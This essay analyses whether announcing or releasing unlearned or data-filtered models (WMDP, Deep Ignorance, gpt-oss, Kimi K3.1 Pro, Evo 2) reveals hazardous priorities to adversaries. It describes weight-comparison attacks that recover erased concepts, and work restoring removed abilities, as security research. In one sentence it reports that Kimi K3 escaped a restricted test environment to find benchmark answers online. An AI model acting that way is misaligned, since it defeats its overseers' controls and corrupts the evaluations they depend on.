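Much of the work on comparing models is about what somebody *added*. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its internal activity. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) report that the best earlier method gave only a vague description of the domain, while theirs recovered specific implanted facts from the two models' outputs, without the weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an add-on that reports in words a hidden topic that someone has trained into a model.

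Removals are harder to identify this way, since a model tends to produce text about a subject it has learned but not about one it has lost. A comparison also picks up damage that the developer never intended. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares models before and after unlearning to predict such side effects. An outsider who sees a list of changes still has to work out which ones were intended.

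In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) largely solved that problem for image and video generators. They erased between one and 20 concepts, mostly everyday objects such as churches, from five public models. They then compared the altered weights with the originals to work out which concepts had been erased and how many, a search that took seconds. A trial counted as a success only if they named every erased concept and no others. They succeeded in all trials in nearly every setting, and the lowest success rate was 90%, for one video model with three erased concepts.

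The attack's success depended mostly on access to the weights. When Deng and colleagues erased five concepts and instead compared images generated by the two versions, they found between 16% and 52% of the erased concepts, even though they had told the attacker how many to look for.

Deng and colleagues also make an argument that applies to language models. Suppose a company erases a few people's likenesses from an image model to protect their privacy. The original model is still public and can still draw those people, but it can also draw thousands of others, so only comparing the two models shows whom the company chose to protect. This supports the critics' reply to the argument that base models are already public.

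The method needs a list of candidate words that includes the erased concepts. Ordinary vocabulary was enough when the erased concept was churches, and the researchers designed their search to handle tens of thousands of words. A dictionary might not contain a hazardous technique, because the technique may have no everyday name or may be dangerous only as a combination of familiar steps.

The nearest evidence on hazardous knowledge in language models comes from Zhong and Raghunathan. They compared three unlearned models, all published by other researchers, with their base models to find the directions in which each model's weights had changed most. They flagged any conversation that strongly involved those directions. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the method flagged 91% of completed answers about the books. For a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity,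 it flagged 36% of answers on those subjects.

The lower figure is still enough to identify a removed subject, because the method flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations with the same model. An outsider who asked 20 questions on a removed subject would expect about seven flags, compared with well under one for an unrelated subject. The method would be poor at identifying a single removed item, since about two thirds of the individual questions on the removed subjects raised no flag.

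Zhong and Raghunathan also searched without a target in mind. They ran a large set of everyday conversations through each model and looked at the ones that stood out most. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. The two models that had unlearned harmful material produced nonsense when a conversation touched on it. The search can only find subjects that come up in the conversations, so it is more likely to detect popular novels than obscure branches of biology. Without a base model, the researchers' method worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

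### What the experiments assume about attackers

In all of these experiments, the attacker is a procedure written by researchers who had already decided to look. The success rates are therefore evidence about p₁, the probability that outsiders can see a removal, but not about p₃, the probability that adversaries notice and act. None of the studies recruited people to test whether a gap in a model made them more interested in the subject, or counted how many people download two versions of a model to compare them.

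The experiments show that the computing required is unlikely to deter anyone. Mou and colleagues needed about 30 hours of computing on graphics processors to run each attack on all their models, and Deng and colleagues needed only seconds per model. Skill is a larger obstacle, at least until someone packages these methods as easy tools. The people known to have made such comparisons are researchers, some of whom had auditing in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan offer theirs as a way to check a model for hidden behaviour before using it, and the FUMA tests could help a regulator confirm that a company had tried to remove someone's data. So methods that reveal a removal to adversaries can contribute to D, the benefit to defenders, as well as to S.

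### Four ways to release an unlearned model

How much an outsider can learn depends on which versions of a model are public and who made the change. The experiments suggest that this amount differs across four patterns of release.

**Removal with no public base model.** Outsiders have only the altered model to examine. A public test will usually show that a domain is missing, especially if other models of similar size do well on it. Evidence about what specifically is missing within the domain is weaker. The gradient test needs a list of candidates and works best when outsiders can tell which weights the developer altered, while the method of Zhong and Raghunathan becomes unreliable. Outsiders also have difficulty distinguishing knowledge the model lost from knowledge it never had. A developer may have no base model to release, for instance because it filtered the data for the only model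 it trained, and so may not be trying to hide anything. A developer that started from somebody else's public model can also wrongly believe that outsiders have no base model for comparison, when they can trace the ancestry.

**A paired release.** When a developer publishes two models that differ only in whether knowledge was removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered and unfiltered models, outsiders can make every comparison described above. But developers who publish pairs generally explain what they removed and want people to compare the models, so experiments add detail to what the developer has already disclosed. Comparing weights works when a developer made one model by altering the other. Two models trained separately differ in almost all their weights, so an outsider would probably have to compare their answers instead.

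**Unlearning by third parties.** Anyone can download a public model, remove something and publish the result. Because the original is available, the two versions are easy to compare. All three models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined are of this kind. The comparison reveals the third party's opinion. If a university group removed the contents of a public benchmark to test a method, an adversary who identifies what was removed learns nothing about the original developer. A third party with private evidence, such as a government laboratory, would reveal more. However, the weights do not show which kind of group made the change, and an adversary would have to find the model among thousands of other variants.

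A new concern stands out most clearly when a developer replaces a published model with a version that lacks knowledge of one more subtopic. Topics the developer had already removed are missing from both versions, so they don't appear as differences between the two.

In the earlier illustration with 1,000 subtopics, suppose the first version lacks ten, all on public hazard lists, and the update also lacks an eleventh that is on no list. Comparing the two versions isolates the eleventh, which could have been any of the other 990, so the signal is log₂(990), or about 10 bits. If the developer had instead removed all eleven at once from a public base model, an observer who knew the lists could have ruled out the ten expected subtopics and reached the same answer, but one who didn't would have seen eleven gaps and been log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, short of identifying the surprising one. An update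 therefore lets people who have never read a hazard list identify the surprising subtopic, and the information is most likely to be new to them.

When the developer published the first version, it was either willing to release knowledge of the subtopic or had not thought about it. Something later led it to remove that knowledge, perhaps a safety test or a government warning. An observer can look for the cause by comparing the date of the update with the news.

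Withdrawing the first version of a model doesn't prevent its comparison with the unlearned version, because copies stay in circulation. Lewis and colleagues warn about this kind of late attempt at secrecy, and in this case outsiders can measure it.

None of the experiments tested this pattern with hazardous knowledge. Deng and colleagues compared models that were identical apart from the erased concepts, but a developer who updates a language model usually adds new training data and fixes faults at the same time. An outsider comparing the two versions would find many changes and have to work out which of them was a removal.

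## Research releases that publish models with and without the knowledge

Research teams generally announce what they removed and describe how, so the critics' first claim, that outsiders can see the removal, is true of these releases. The critics' second claim, that the removal reveals something new about what specialists consider hazardous, may or may not be true. Two projects documented their choices in enough detail to check this.

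### The WMDP questions and models

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, developed it with the company Scale AI and a large group of academics and consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. At the time, governments and AI companies tested models for hazardous knowledge mostly in private, and the team argued that this secrecy kept other researchers from working on ways to remove such knowledge. An early announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* listed 4,157 questions, while the revised version has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology.

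The experts first wrote threat models, which set out the stages of an attack, and then wrote questions for those stages. The paper names the resulting categories and gives the number of questions in each. Biology has six categories, including one for virology with both peaceful and harmful uses. For cybersecurity, the paper also lists about twenty search terms the team used to collect text. A reader can therefore learn which subtopics a group of specialists worried about in 2024 without examining a model.

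The team also removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open-weight models that other developers had already published. Its method, RMU, belongs to the family that pushes a model's internal activity towards noise. Let *h*₀(*t*) be the original model's activity in one layer when it processes a piece of text *t*, and let *h*(*t*) be the altered model's. RMU looks for weights that minimise

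average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c·u*‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the retain set

Here *u* is a random direction that stays the same throughout, *c* sets how far the activity should move along it, and α sets how much weight the retained text gets. The first term scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, and the second keeps its processing of other text as it was. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports these accuracies before and after unlearning, where guessing would score 25%:

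| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Anyone with the public questions can see that these domains are missing, but some harmless related knowledge is missing too. The team used general encyclopedia text as the retain set because RMU worked better when that set had little in common with the material to be forgotten. The method therefore had no examples of harmless virology to preserve. With an early version of RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its accuracy on college biology hardly changed. An outsider could tell that virology knowledge had been removed, but not which part of it had worried the team.

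The missing subjects also don't reliably show what the team considered hazardous. The team wrote questions on chemistry but left chemistry in the models because it was unsure that removing it would be worth the damage to their general abilities. In a separate exercise, it tested removing physics, law and economics, and published forget sets for all three. It chose these subjects because they were fairly distinct from others and had enough test questions, not because it considered them hazardous.

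CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face offers the questions, the three unlearned models and several collections of text. It shows about 25,700 recent downloads of the questions, compared with 201 of the unlearned Zephyr model and 26 of the unlearned Mixtral. These counts don't show who downloaded anything or why, but they suggest that any attention WMDP draws to hazardous subjects comes mainly from the questions and very little from the knowledge missing from the models.

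### How the team tried not to advertise hazards

The paper's risk assessment concedes that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. The team knew the literature on the subject. Kevin Esvelt, a co-author, had left the citations out of a paragraph of his own article on information hazards. The paper cites that article and the one by Lewis and colleagues to explain why the team did not simply collect sensitive information and test models on it.

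The experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material. Some questions cover precursors, which a person would have to understand first. Others cover neighbouring topics. In some areas of chemistry, for example, possible questions range from harmless to very sensitive, and the experts wrote theirs near the boundary. Because a cyberweapon combines several components, the cybersecurity questions cover individual components, preferably those with mainly offensive uses. The team expected that removing this surrounding knowledge would also remove the hazardous knowledge that depends on it. The unlearned Zephyr model also did poorly on the 122 biology questions that the team held back, which suggests that this worked, at least in that model.

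The 1,273 questions are spread over six broad categories of biology, so they only roughly indicate the hazards they surround, though it seems true in principle that enough questions around a hazard would reveal it. Noticing what the questions avoid would also take considerable expertise, and people with that expertise are the least likely to need the hint.

The team screened the questions in several rounds and immediately dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged every question in those fields. With the help of outside lawyers, the team then checked the publication against American export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technical information. The legal review could establish whether the team was allowed to publish a question, but the experts had to judge whether the question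 would make a subject more tempting to an attacker. The paper reports no test of that effect.

The paper describes the 122 withheld questions only as biology questions with sensitive information. An outsider learns that specialists could write such questions and preferred not to publish them, which would surprise few people and hardly narrows an adversary's search.

The biology forget set is available only on application. It contains 24,453 papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, including the papers the experts used to write their questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to build WMDP, asks applicants for a name, an email address, institutional affiliations and a list of collaborators. Applicants agree not to share the data without permission.

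Applicants can enter "N/A" as their affiliation on the form and are told to write in if they have not received the data within 24 hours. This suggests the check is quick, although the form does not show how SecureBio decides whom to refuse. CAIS's page shows 565 recent downloads of the set, so a fair number of people appear to have passed, even if some downloaded it more than once.

The papers are already published, so the gate protects only the selection. How much the selection would help an adversary depends on its size. Someone who obtained all 24,453 papers and wanted the single most dangerous one would still need log₂(24,453), or about 14.6 bits, of information to find it. The gate probably matters more as a limit on training data, because a large collection of expert-chosen text on one subject is useful for training a model and takes time and money to put together.

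### What the team would not list

The paper says that "not all areas of dual-use biology can be publicly listed" in an open benchmark. To choose the biology categories, the team consulted outside biosecurity experts and included areas that it thought would add little risk while showing what models should not disclose. The team also says it left out additional information about one late stage of a biological attack.

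The statement lends critics considerable support, because it shows that a group including biosecurity specialists believed that merely naming certain areas would be harmful, even without technical content. If so, public lists cannot contain everything that specialists worry about, and defenders overstate their case when they say that all the priorities are already public. A model whose removed knowledge closely matched the unlisted areas could reveal something that the WMDP team deliberately withheld.

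Defenders also gain something from it, because the same specialists judged six categories and more than a thousand questions safe to publish. The paper says that parts of the material consist mainly of knowledge that someone with little skill can easily find online. If the specialists were right, a developer who removes only what WMDP covers reveals very little. The statement reveals that unlisted areas exist, which any specialist would have assumed, but it does not identify them.

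Neither side can strengthen its case much further with this evidence. The experts are giving an informed opinion when they judge some names dangerous and others not. The paper has no data on how adversaries respond to a named subject, and I know of no way the team could have collected any before publishing.

The test on the 122 withheld questions suggests that a developer can sometimes remove unlisted knowledge without identifying it. Imprecise removal removes some harmless knowledge too, as the virology scores show, but it hides the items that matter most.

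### Later models that carry the benchmark's name

Other researchers have used WMDP to test new unlearning methods and published the resulting models. One example is OPTML-Group's *SimNPO-WMDP-llama3-8b*, named after the unlearning method, the benchmark and the base model. The model's page links to the WMDP questions and identifies the base model as Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already public.

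An outsider can identify a removal like this one without the detection methods described earlier. But because the removal copies a public benchmark, someone who already knows WMDP learns nothing new about hazards from it. Someone who had never heard of WMDP could discover it through the model, which is a small attention hazard, but could find it just as easily by searching for information on dangerous knowledge in AI models.

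Models like this may give other developers some cover. When a benchmark is popular, the most likely explanation for a model that fails its questions is that somebody was testing an unlearning method. A developer who removed the same material because of a private concern would look much like the researchers, so an observer would learn less from that removal than if nobody had used WMDP. This cover doesn't extend to subtopics outside the benchmark, because a model that also lacked one of those would stand out from the others.

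### Eighteen models and one private dataset

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed the *Deep Ignorance* project for comparison from the outset. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models in 2025 and revised the paper for a conference in 2026. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. The suite is unusually complete:

- One baseline trained on unfiltered data.
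- Five models trained on data filtered to different degrees.
- Four snapshots date from before the last phase of training, one of them unfiltered.
- Six models combine the baseline or a filtered model with an added safeguard that disrupts the processing of hazardous text.
- Two filtered models also trained on deliberately false biology.

The many published versions were meant to let other researchers study how removing part of the training data changes a model. In an unlearned model, the effects of missing knowledge are hard to separate from the side effects of the unlearning. Models trained without that data make a cleaner comparison because they never learned the material.

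O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from WMDP's gated forget set. They used a language model to extract scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text from 15,231 papers in the set. A second pass checked that each term was relevant to biological risk, and the finished blocklist has 6,178 terms. The strong filter discarded any document with at least two matches. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training collection (about 34.5 million out of 410 million) and 9.36% of those in the last phase.

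O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer would have to define the limits of acceptable knowledge carefully. They did not attempt this and used performance on WMDP as their goal. Their filtered models therefore reflect almost no independent judgement about which parts of biology are dangerous.

Comparing the filtered models with each other reveals very little beyond the gap between filtered and baseline models that the paper already reports. On the WMDP biology questions that are hardest to guess, the baseline answered 43.0% correctly, while four models with different combinations of strict and mild filtering answered between 34.0% and 36.8%. These four scores are too close together for an outsider to infer the boundary each filter used.

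An outsider who tested a model on the original questions would get an even less reliable result. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on WMDP's biology section. Three language models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions when they saw only the answer choices. A model could therefore lose the knowledge and still get a respectable score. The team removed those 405 questions to produce the harder set.

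### How much the withheld data protects

O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code, and they say which data they trained on. They argue that the project carries little risk because it uses only existing proxy datasets, introduces no new attacks, and releases models weaker than others already available. They still withheld the documents that the filter removed, "in an abundance of caution".

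The documents are still in the public collection of web pages they came from. The paper also describes the filter in detail and includes a random sample of 100 terms from the blocklist. A skilled person could probably produce a similar set of documents, so withholding the data does little more than delay that person.

The set would also disappoint anyone who obtained it, because many of its documents are probably off target. In one of the team's tests, 58% of the documents that the blocklist flagged were on target, and in another, which included ordinary web pages, only 44% were. The share in the real collection is probably much lower. A milder filter, which discarded a flagged document only if a second program rated it more likely than not to be on target, removed 0.94% of the main collection. By that standard, only about one in nine of the documents that the strong filter discarded was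 about the subject. The printed sample also suggests this, since it includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics". Identifying one particular document among 34.5 million takes about 25 bits of information, compared with 14.6 for one paper in the WMDP forget set.

SecureBio's gate matters more than the decision to withhold the web documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data may be the main bottleneck for anyone trying to restore a model's removed knowledge. They point to the cost of building WMDP and expect a genuinely hazardous collection to be harder to assemble than a proxy. Experts chose the small forget set, so it is closer to what such a person would want than the discarded web pages, most of which nobody would have picked.

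Withholding the discarded documents may still be sensible. It denies a ready-made file to people who would not bother to make their own, who in Lewis and colleagues' terms are the less sophisticated attackers most affected by what a publisher makes easy. It also sets a precedent for projects whose discarded data really is dangerous. But it keeps other researchers from readily checking what the filter removed by mistake, which would be useful because the filter discards about one document in twelve.

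### Public proxies and private assessments

Both projects show that specialists worry about biology, and WMDP shows that they also worry about cybersecurity and chemistry. Official hazard lists had covered such subjects long before 2024, so the choice of domains reveals nothing new.

WMDP reveals more about subtopics. Some of its biology categories cover past weapons programmes, which are well known. Others cover what the team believed were emerging areas of risk. The critics' second claim has the best chance of being right about these, because a new concern is less likely to appear on an older list. But this information is in the paper, and the team published it after deciding that the added risk was small. Examining the unlearned models would give a less accurate version of the same information. *Deep Ignorance* adds hardly any new subtopics, since its filter was built from WMDP's papers.

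Both teams were most careful with individual items. WMDP published individual questions, but experts chose them because they were not the dangerous ones. The WMDP team withheld the 122 most sensitive questions and restricted access to the papers, and O'Brien and colleagues kept the discarded documents private. An adversary who studied everything in both releases would probably get a reading list but no particular item to pursue.

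That is mildly reassuring about research releases but weak evidence about commercial ones. Both research teams asked what they could safely publish before they chose a target, so their removals unsurprisingly reveal little. A company, unlike either research team, may start from private tests showing that its model gives real help with a subject, and remove the subject for that reason.

Adversaries also have little reason to examine the research models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their baseline reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, well below the 75% that Yi-34B scored before unlearning. A capable new commercial model would attract far more scrutiny, so even if nobody misused the research releases, that would be weak evidence about what would happen after a commercial release.

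Research teams and companies also differ in how much they explain. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders have to infer those details about commercial models from vague announcements and test results.

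## Released models whose developers announced a removed category

Companies that announce they have removed hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model have usually filtered its training data. No developer appears to have used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a widely used open-weight model. The closest examples are research models such as the unlearned Zephyr, whose page shows about 200 recent downloads.

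A company that trains its own model can filter material out of the training data, which has been harder to undo than unlearning. Unlearning is more useful to people who start with a model someone else has trained, most of whom are researchers.

Filtering training data requires a rule about what to leave out, just as unlearning requires a forget set, and developers who announce either reveal what they considered hazardous. But with filtering, there is no base model to compare and there are no traces of unlearning in the weights, so observers depend more on the accuracy of the developer's description.

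### gpt-oss and the reused filter

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and they spread quickly. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads a month after its release as the open model Kimi K2 Thinking had a month after its own.

OpenAI reports in its model card, the document describing the models and their safety tests, that it filtered the training text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The card doesn't give the filters' rules or the amount of text they removed. OpenAI did not release unfiltered versions of the models.

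The four subjects are a standard grouping that armies and emergency services used long before language models existed, so naming them reveals almost nothing. The emphasis on biology reveals slightly more. An observer who had thought OpenAI equally likely to emphasize any of the four would gain two bits of information. But OpenAI had said the month before that it was treating ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and anyone who knew that would have expected the emphasis on biology.

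The reuse also makes the removal less informative. OpenAI built this filter for a model it launched in May 2024, so the filter cannot reflect anything the company learned from testing gpt-oss. It may still reflect earlier private tests.

It is unclear how much harm the filter prevents. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models generally did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology they were at most slightly ahead of existing open models. These results are evidence about the risk of the release as a whole, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much the filter contributed to them.

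### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, provided more evidence about its own removal of knowledge. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and then published the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training on tasks such as coding.

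Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 or 24, 2026. Reports differ on the date, probably because of time zones. Customers could use the model on Moonshot's servers immediately, and the company promised to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face.

Moonshot told the press that it had removed cyber-related data from its training text and its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score. It kept general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, the company said it did not want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

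Maier (2026) gives a fuller account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both, then compared the resulting model with a version trained with them. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, and a model passed a task if it produced a working attack within three attempts.

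Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's figures for two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal prevented 9.5 of those, or about a sixth.

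The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Allowing three attempts per task also hides part of the effect, because a weaker model can fail once or twice and still pass. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 42%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is a rough estimate, but the removal probably reduced the model's reliability by more than the headline scores suggest.

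An outsider comparing the two public versions would not see a removal. K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, so the outsider would naturally conclude that Moonshot had trained it to hack. Seeing the difference would require the version that scored 90.5%, which Moonshot does not appear to have published. Comparing an update with its predecessor isolates a removal only if the developer hasn't improved the same ability in the meantime.

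The opposite mistake would be to infer a deliberate removal from K3's hacking scores, which were low for such a capable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation. The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of a stronger model from Anthropic. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about offensive hacking, so the training data would have contained few answers to them. If that is what happened, the gap in K3 reflected Anthropic's view of what is hazardous, not Moonshot's.

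### Doubts about Moonshot's removal

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has questioned how much the removal achieved. He considers the results on Moonshot's private test weak and worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. People who download a filtered model can supply the missing material themselves, and a more capable model can make better use of it. O'Brien has also said that his paper may have presented filtering too favourably. When he wrote it in 2025, he thought models added little for someone who could already search for the material, but he has since changed his mind because of how much work AI agents can do.

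Another reason to expect a small effect in cybersecurity is that finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program works, which a good coding assistant must also do. If a developer leaves out texts about attacks, a model that is excellent at general programming may still work out much of what they contain. Biology seems easier to filter, since a model can write software well without knowing any virology.

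Other sceptics expected Moonshot to publish weights worse than the model on its servers. No outside group appears to have compared the two directly. Moonshot published its scores before the weights, so if the two models differed, the scores might not apply to the one people downloaded.

Later testing makes it unlikely that the release was trivial. The UK AI Security Institute tested K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) found that on three new ranges, the model was about as capable as a closed Anthropic model from June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest range.

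The result partly supports Moonshot, which had argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro was roughly level with a closed model from June, which fits that claim. In July, AISI had put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, and it concluded that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot may well have kept its promise not to extend the frontier. But on these tests K3.1 Pro is more dangerous than any earlier open model, and the removal did little to change that.

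DeepSeek's score limits the benefit further. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's model, which people could already download, scored slightly higher on the same test than K3.1 Pro did after the removal. Releasing the version that scored 90.5% would have given attackers something new, so the removal had some value, but at most the difference between that version and DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot's announcement revealed little, because the subject it named was an obvious one. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or help find software flaws, which is more specific than anything Moonshot said it had removed. The score of 81% was probably more useful to an attacker, because it showed what the model could still do. Moonshot would have had less reason to publish that score if it had removed nothing.

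### Evo 2 and the viruses it left out

Evo 2 is an AI model of DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with academic and industry partners and released it in 2025. Its training data contains about nine trillion letters of DNA from a wide range of organisms. Researchers use the model to predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences.

Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, say that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data for biosafety reasons. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. The team found that the model handled sequences from the excluded viruses poorly. It also published the training data, so anyone can confirm the exclusion without testing the model.

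This announcement is the most precise of the three. It covers a subtopic, while OpenAI and Moonshot named whole domains. Biologists already classify viruses by the organisms they infect, so there is little doubt about where the boundary lies.

The announced exclusion still reveals very little, because an observer could have guessed it. The excluded group contains every virus that infects people, and a team worried about misuse would be very unlikely to have left those in. It also contains thousands of viruses that infect only crops, insects or fungi, with no ranking to show which virus the team feared most. A narrower exclusion could have revealed much more. If the team had left out only a single unfamiliar family of viruses, readers would have wondered what was special about it.

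The team excluded more than it needed to, which hid its more detailed judgements, as a shared list of removals would. The extra exclusions also made the model less useful to scientists who study plant viruses, for no obvious gain in safety.

The exclusion attracted attention from safety researchers. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, examined whether it would hold and reported restoring some of the missing ability. But people who study safeguards are among those most likely to read that a model has one, and attackers' work is not public, so the paper is weak evidence of who else was interested.

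### The three announcements compared

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, especially biology | Cyber-related data and tasks | Viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| Level of detail | Domain | Domain | Subtopic |
| Is a version without the removal public? | No | No, though the earlier Kimi K3 is | No |
| Stated reason | Safety of the model | To avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability | Biosafety |
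| Reports that the announcement drew adversaries' interest | None known | None known | None known |

The defenders' reply that adversaries can use the base model is weaker here than for the research releases, because none of the developers published an unfiltered version. Other public resources partly substitute for one. DeepSeek's model offers similar hacking ability, and scientific databases hold the viral genomes missing from Evo 2's training data. But these substitutes came from other people, and an adversary has to know what to look for in them.

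The defenders' other reply, that the hazards were already public, is persuasive in all three cases because none of the developers named a category that would have surprised someone who follows the news.

### Commercial reasons to announce a removal

A company can gain from announcing a removal even if the removal has little effect. The announcement may reassure regulators, business customers and journalists, who are more likely to read it than to test the model.

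Moonshot had particular reasons to want to look careful. In July, as Constantin notes, the White House had accused it of using Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from having. In August, K3 had drawn scrutiny when it escaped a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. China's draft export controls were also open for public comment. An observer therefore cannot easily tell whether Moonshot removed the category because it judged the knowledge dangerous or because it was under pressure, though none of this shows that its stated reason was insincere.

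Companies that want credit for removing hazardous knowledge will tend to announce the removal of subjects their audience already fears, because removals that need explaining are harder to publicize. Announced removals are therefore likely to reveal less about what developers consider hazardous than removals in general do. A company with a private and unusual concern has good reason not to mention it.

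An announcement can also overstate what the developer did. Headlines about K3.1 Pro said that Moonshot had curbed or cut the model's hacking skills, but this was true only compared with a version that nobody outside the company had seen. The released model solved more than twice as many of the hacking tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot published the figures for this comparison. OpenAI published no comparable figures for gpt-oss, so readers cannot tell whether its filter did more or less than Moonshot's.

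An overstated removal reveals as much about what the developer considers hazardous as an effective one, but prevents less harm. The worst case would be an ineffective removal of a surprising subject, since it would point adversaries to the subject and leave them a model that could help with it. K3.1 Pro is not such a case, mainly because hacking is such an obvious subject. The announcement could still mislead defenders. For example, hospital staff who read only the headlines might conclude that the newest open model threatened their network less than the last one.

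### What a few releases cannot show

The lack of any report that these announcements attracted adversaries is weak evidence that they didn't. Even if observers were certain to notice every such case, finding none in three releases would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 63% per release. At that rate, each release would have a 37% chance of no incident, and all three would have none about 5% of the time.

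Observers would also miss most cases. People planning an attack don't explain how they chose their methods, and download counts don't distinguish them from students. Even if someone used K3.1 Pro to break into a network, investigators would have no obvious way to tell whether the attacker chose it because of the announcement or because it was capable and free.

The three cases are also a poor test of the critics' worry at its strongest, because all three developers chose to announce their removals and named broad or predictable categories. Evidence that announcing an obvious hazard is harmless would not show what happens when a capable commercial model lacks one narrow subject that no public list mentions. No developer has announced a removal like that, and an unannounced one might look to outsiders like an ordinary weakness.

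## Comparing removals with what was already public

OpenAI, Moonshot and the Arc Institute each announced a removal that a well-informed reader could have guessed. Defenders claim, more specifically, that official or expert bodies had already published the same priorities. Anyone can check this by comparing the removed categories with the published lists.

### The main hazard lists

Most official lists exist to control physical materials. In the United States, laboratories need government approval to hold anything on the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List*. The list has 63 entries, nearly all of them single organisms or toxins, and 19 concern only livestock or crops. The health and agriculture departments, which keep the list, label the 15 entries they consider most open to deliberate misuse as Tier 1. They publish some of their reasoning in the Federal Register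 (2024), the government's official journal, where the criteria include how long an agent persists in the environment and how much it would strain health care.

The Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls, has a longer list. Its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) contains 103 organisms and toxins, and also covers some genetic material by function, such as genes from listed bacteria that could make another organism more harmful. A separate warning list has seven more entries, and according to a footnote, members intend to move certain strains from it to the main list. Outsiders can therefore see part of what these governments plan to control next. The group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers equipment, technology and software.

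In its chair's statement of June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) argues that publishing these lists strengthens norms against chemical and biological weapons, and notes that many countries outside the group use them too. Its members evidently think these benefits justify any attention the lists draw to their contents. But members can also restrict trade in the listed materials, whereas a developer has no such control over knowledge.

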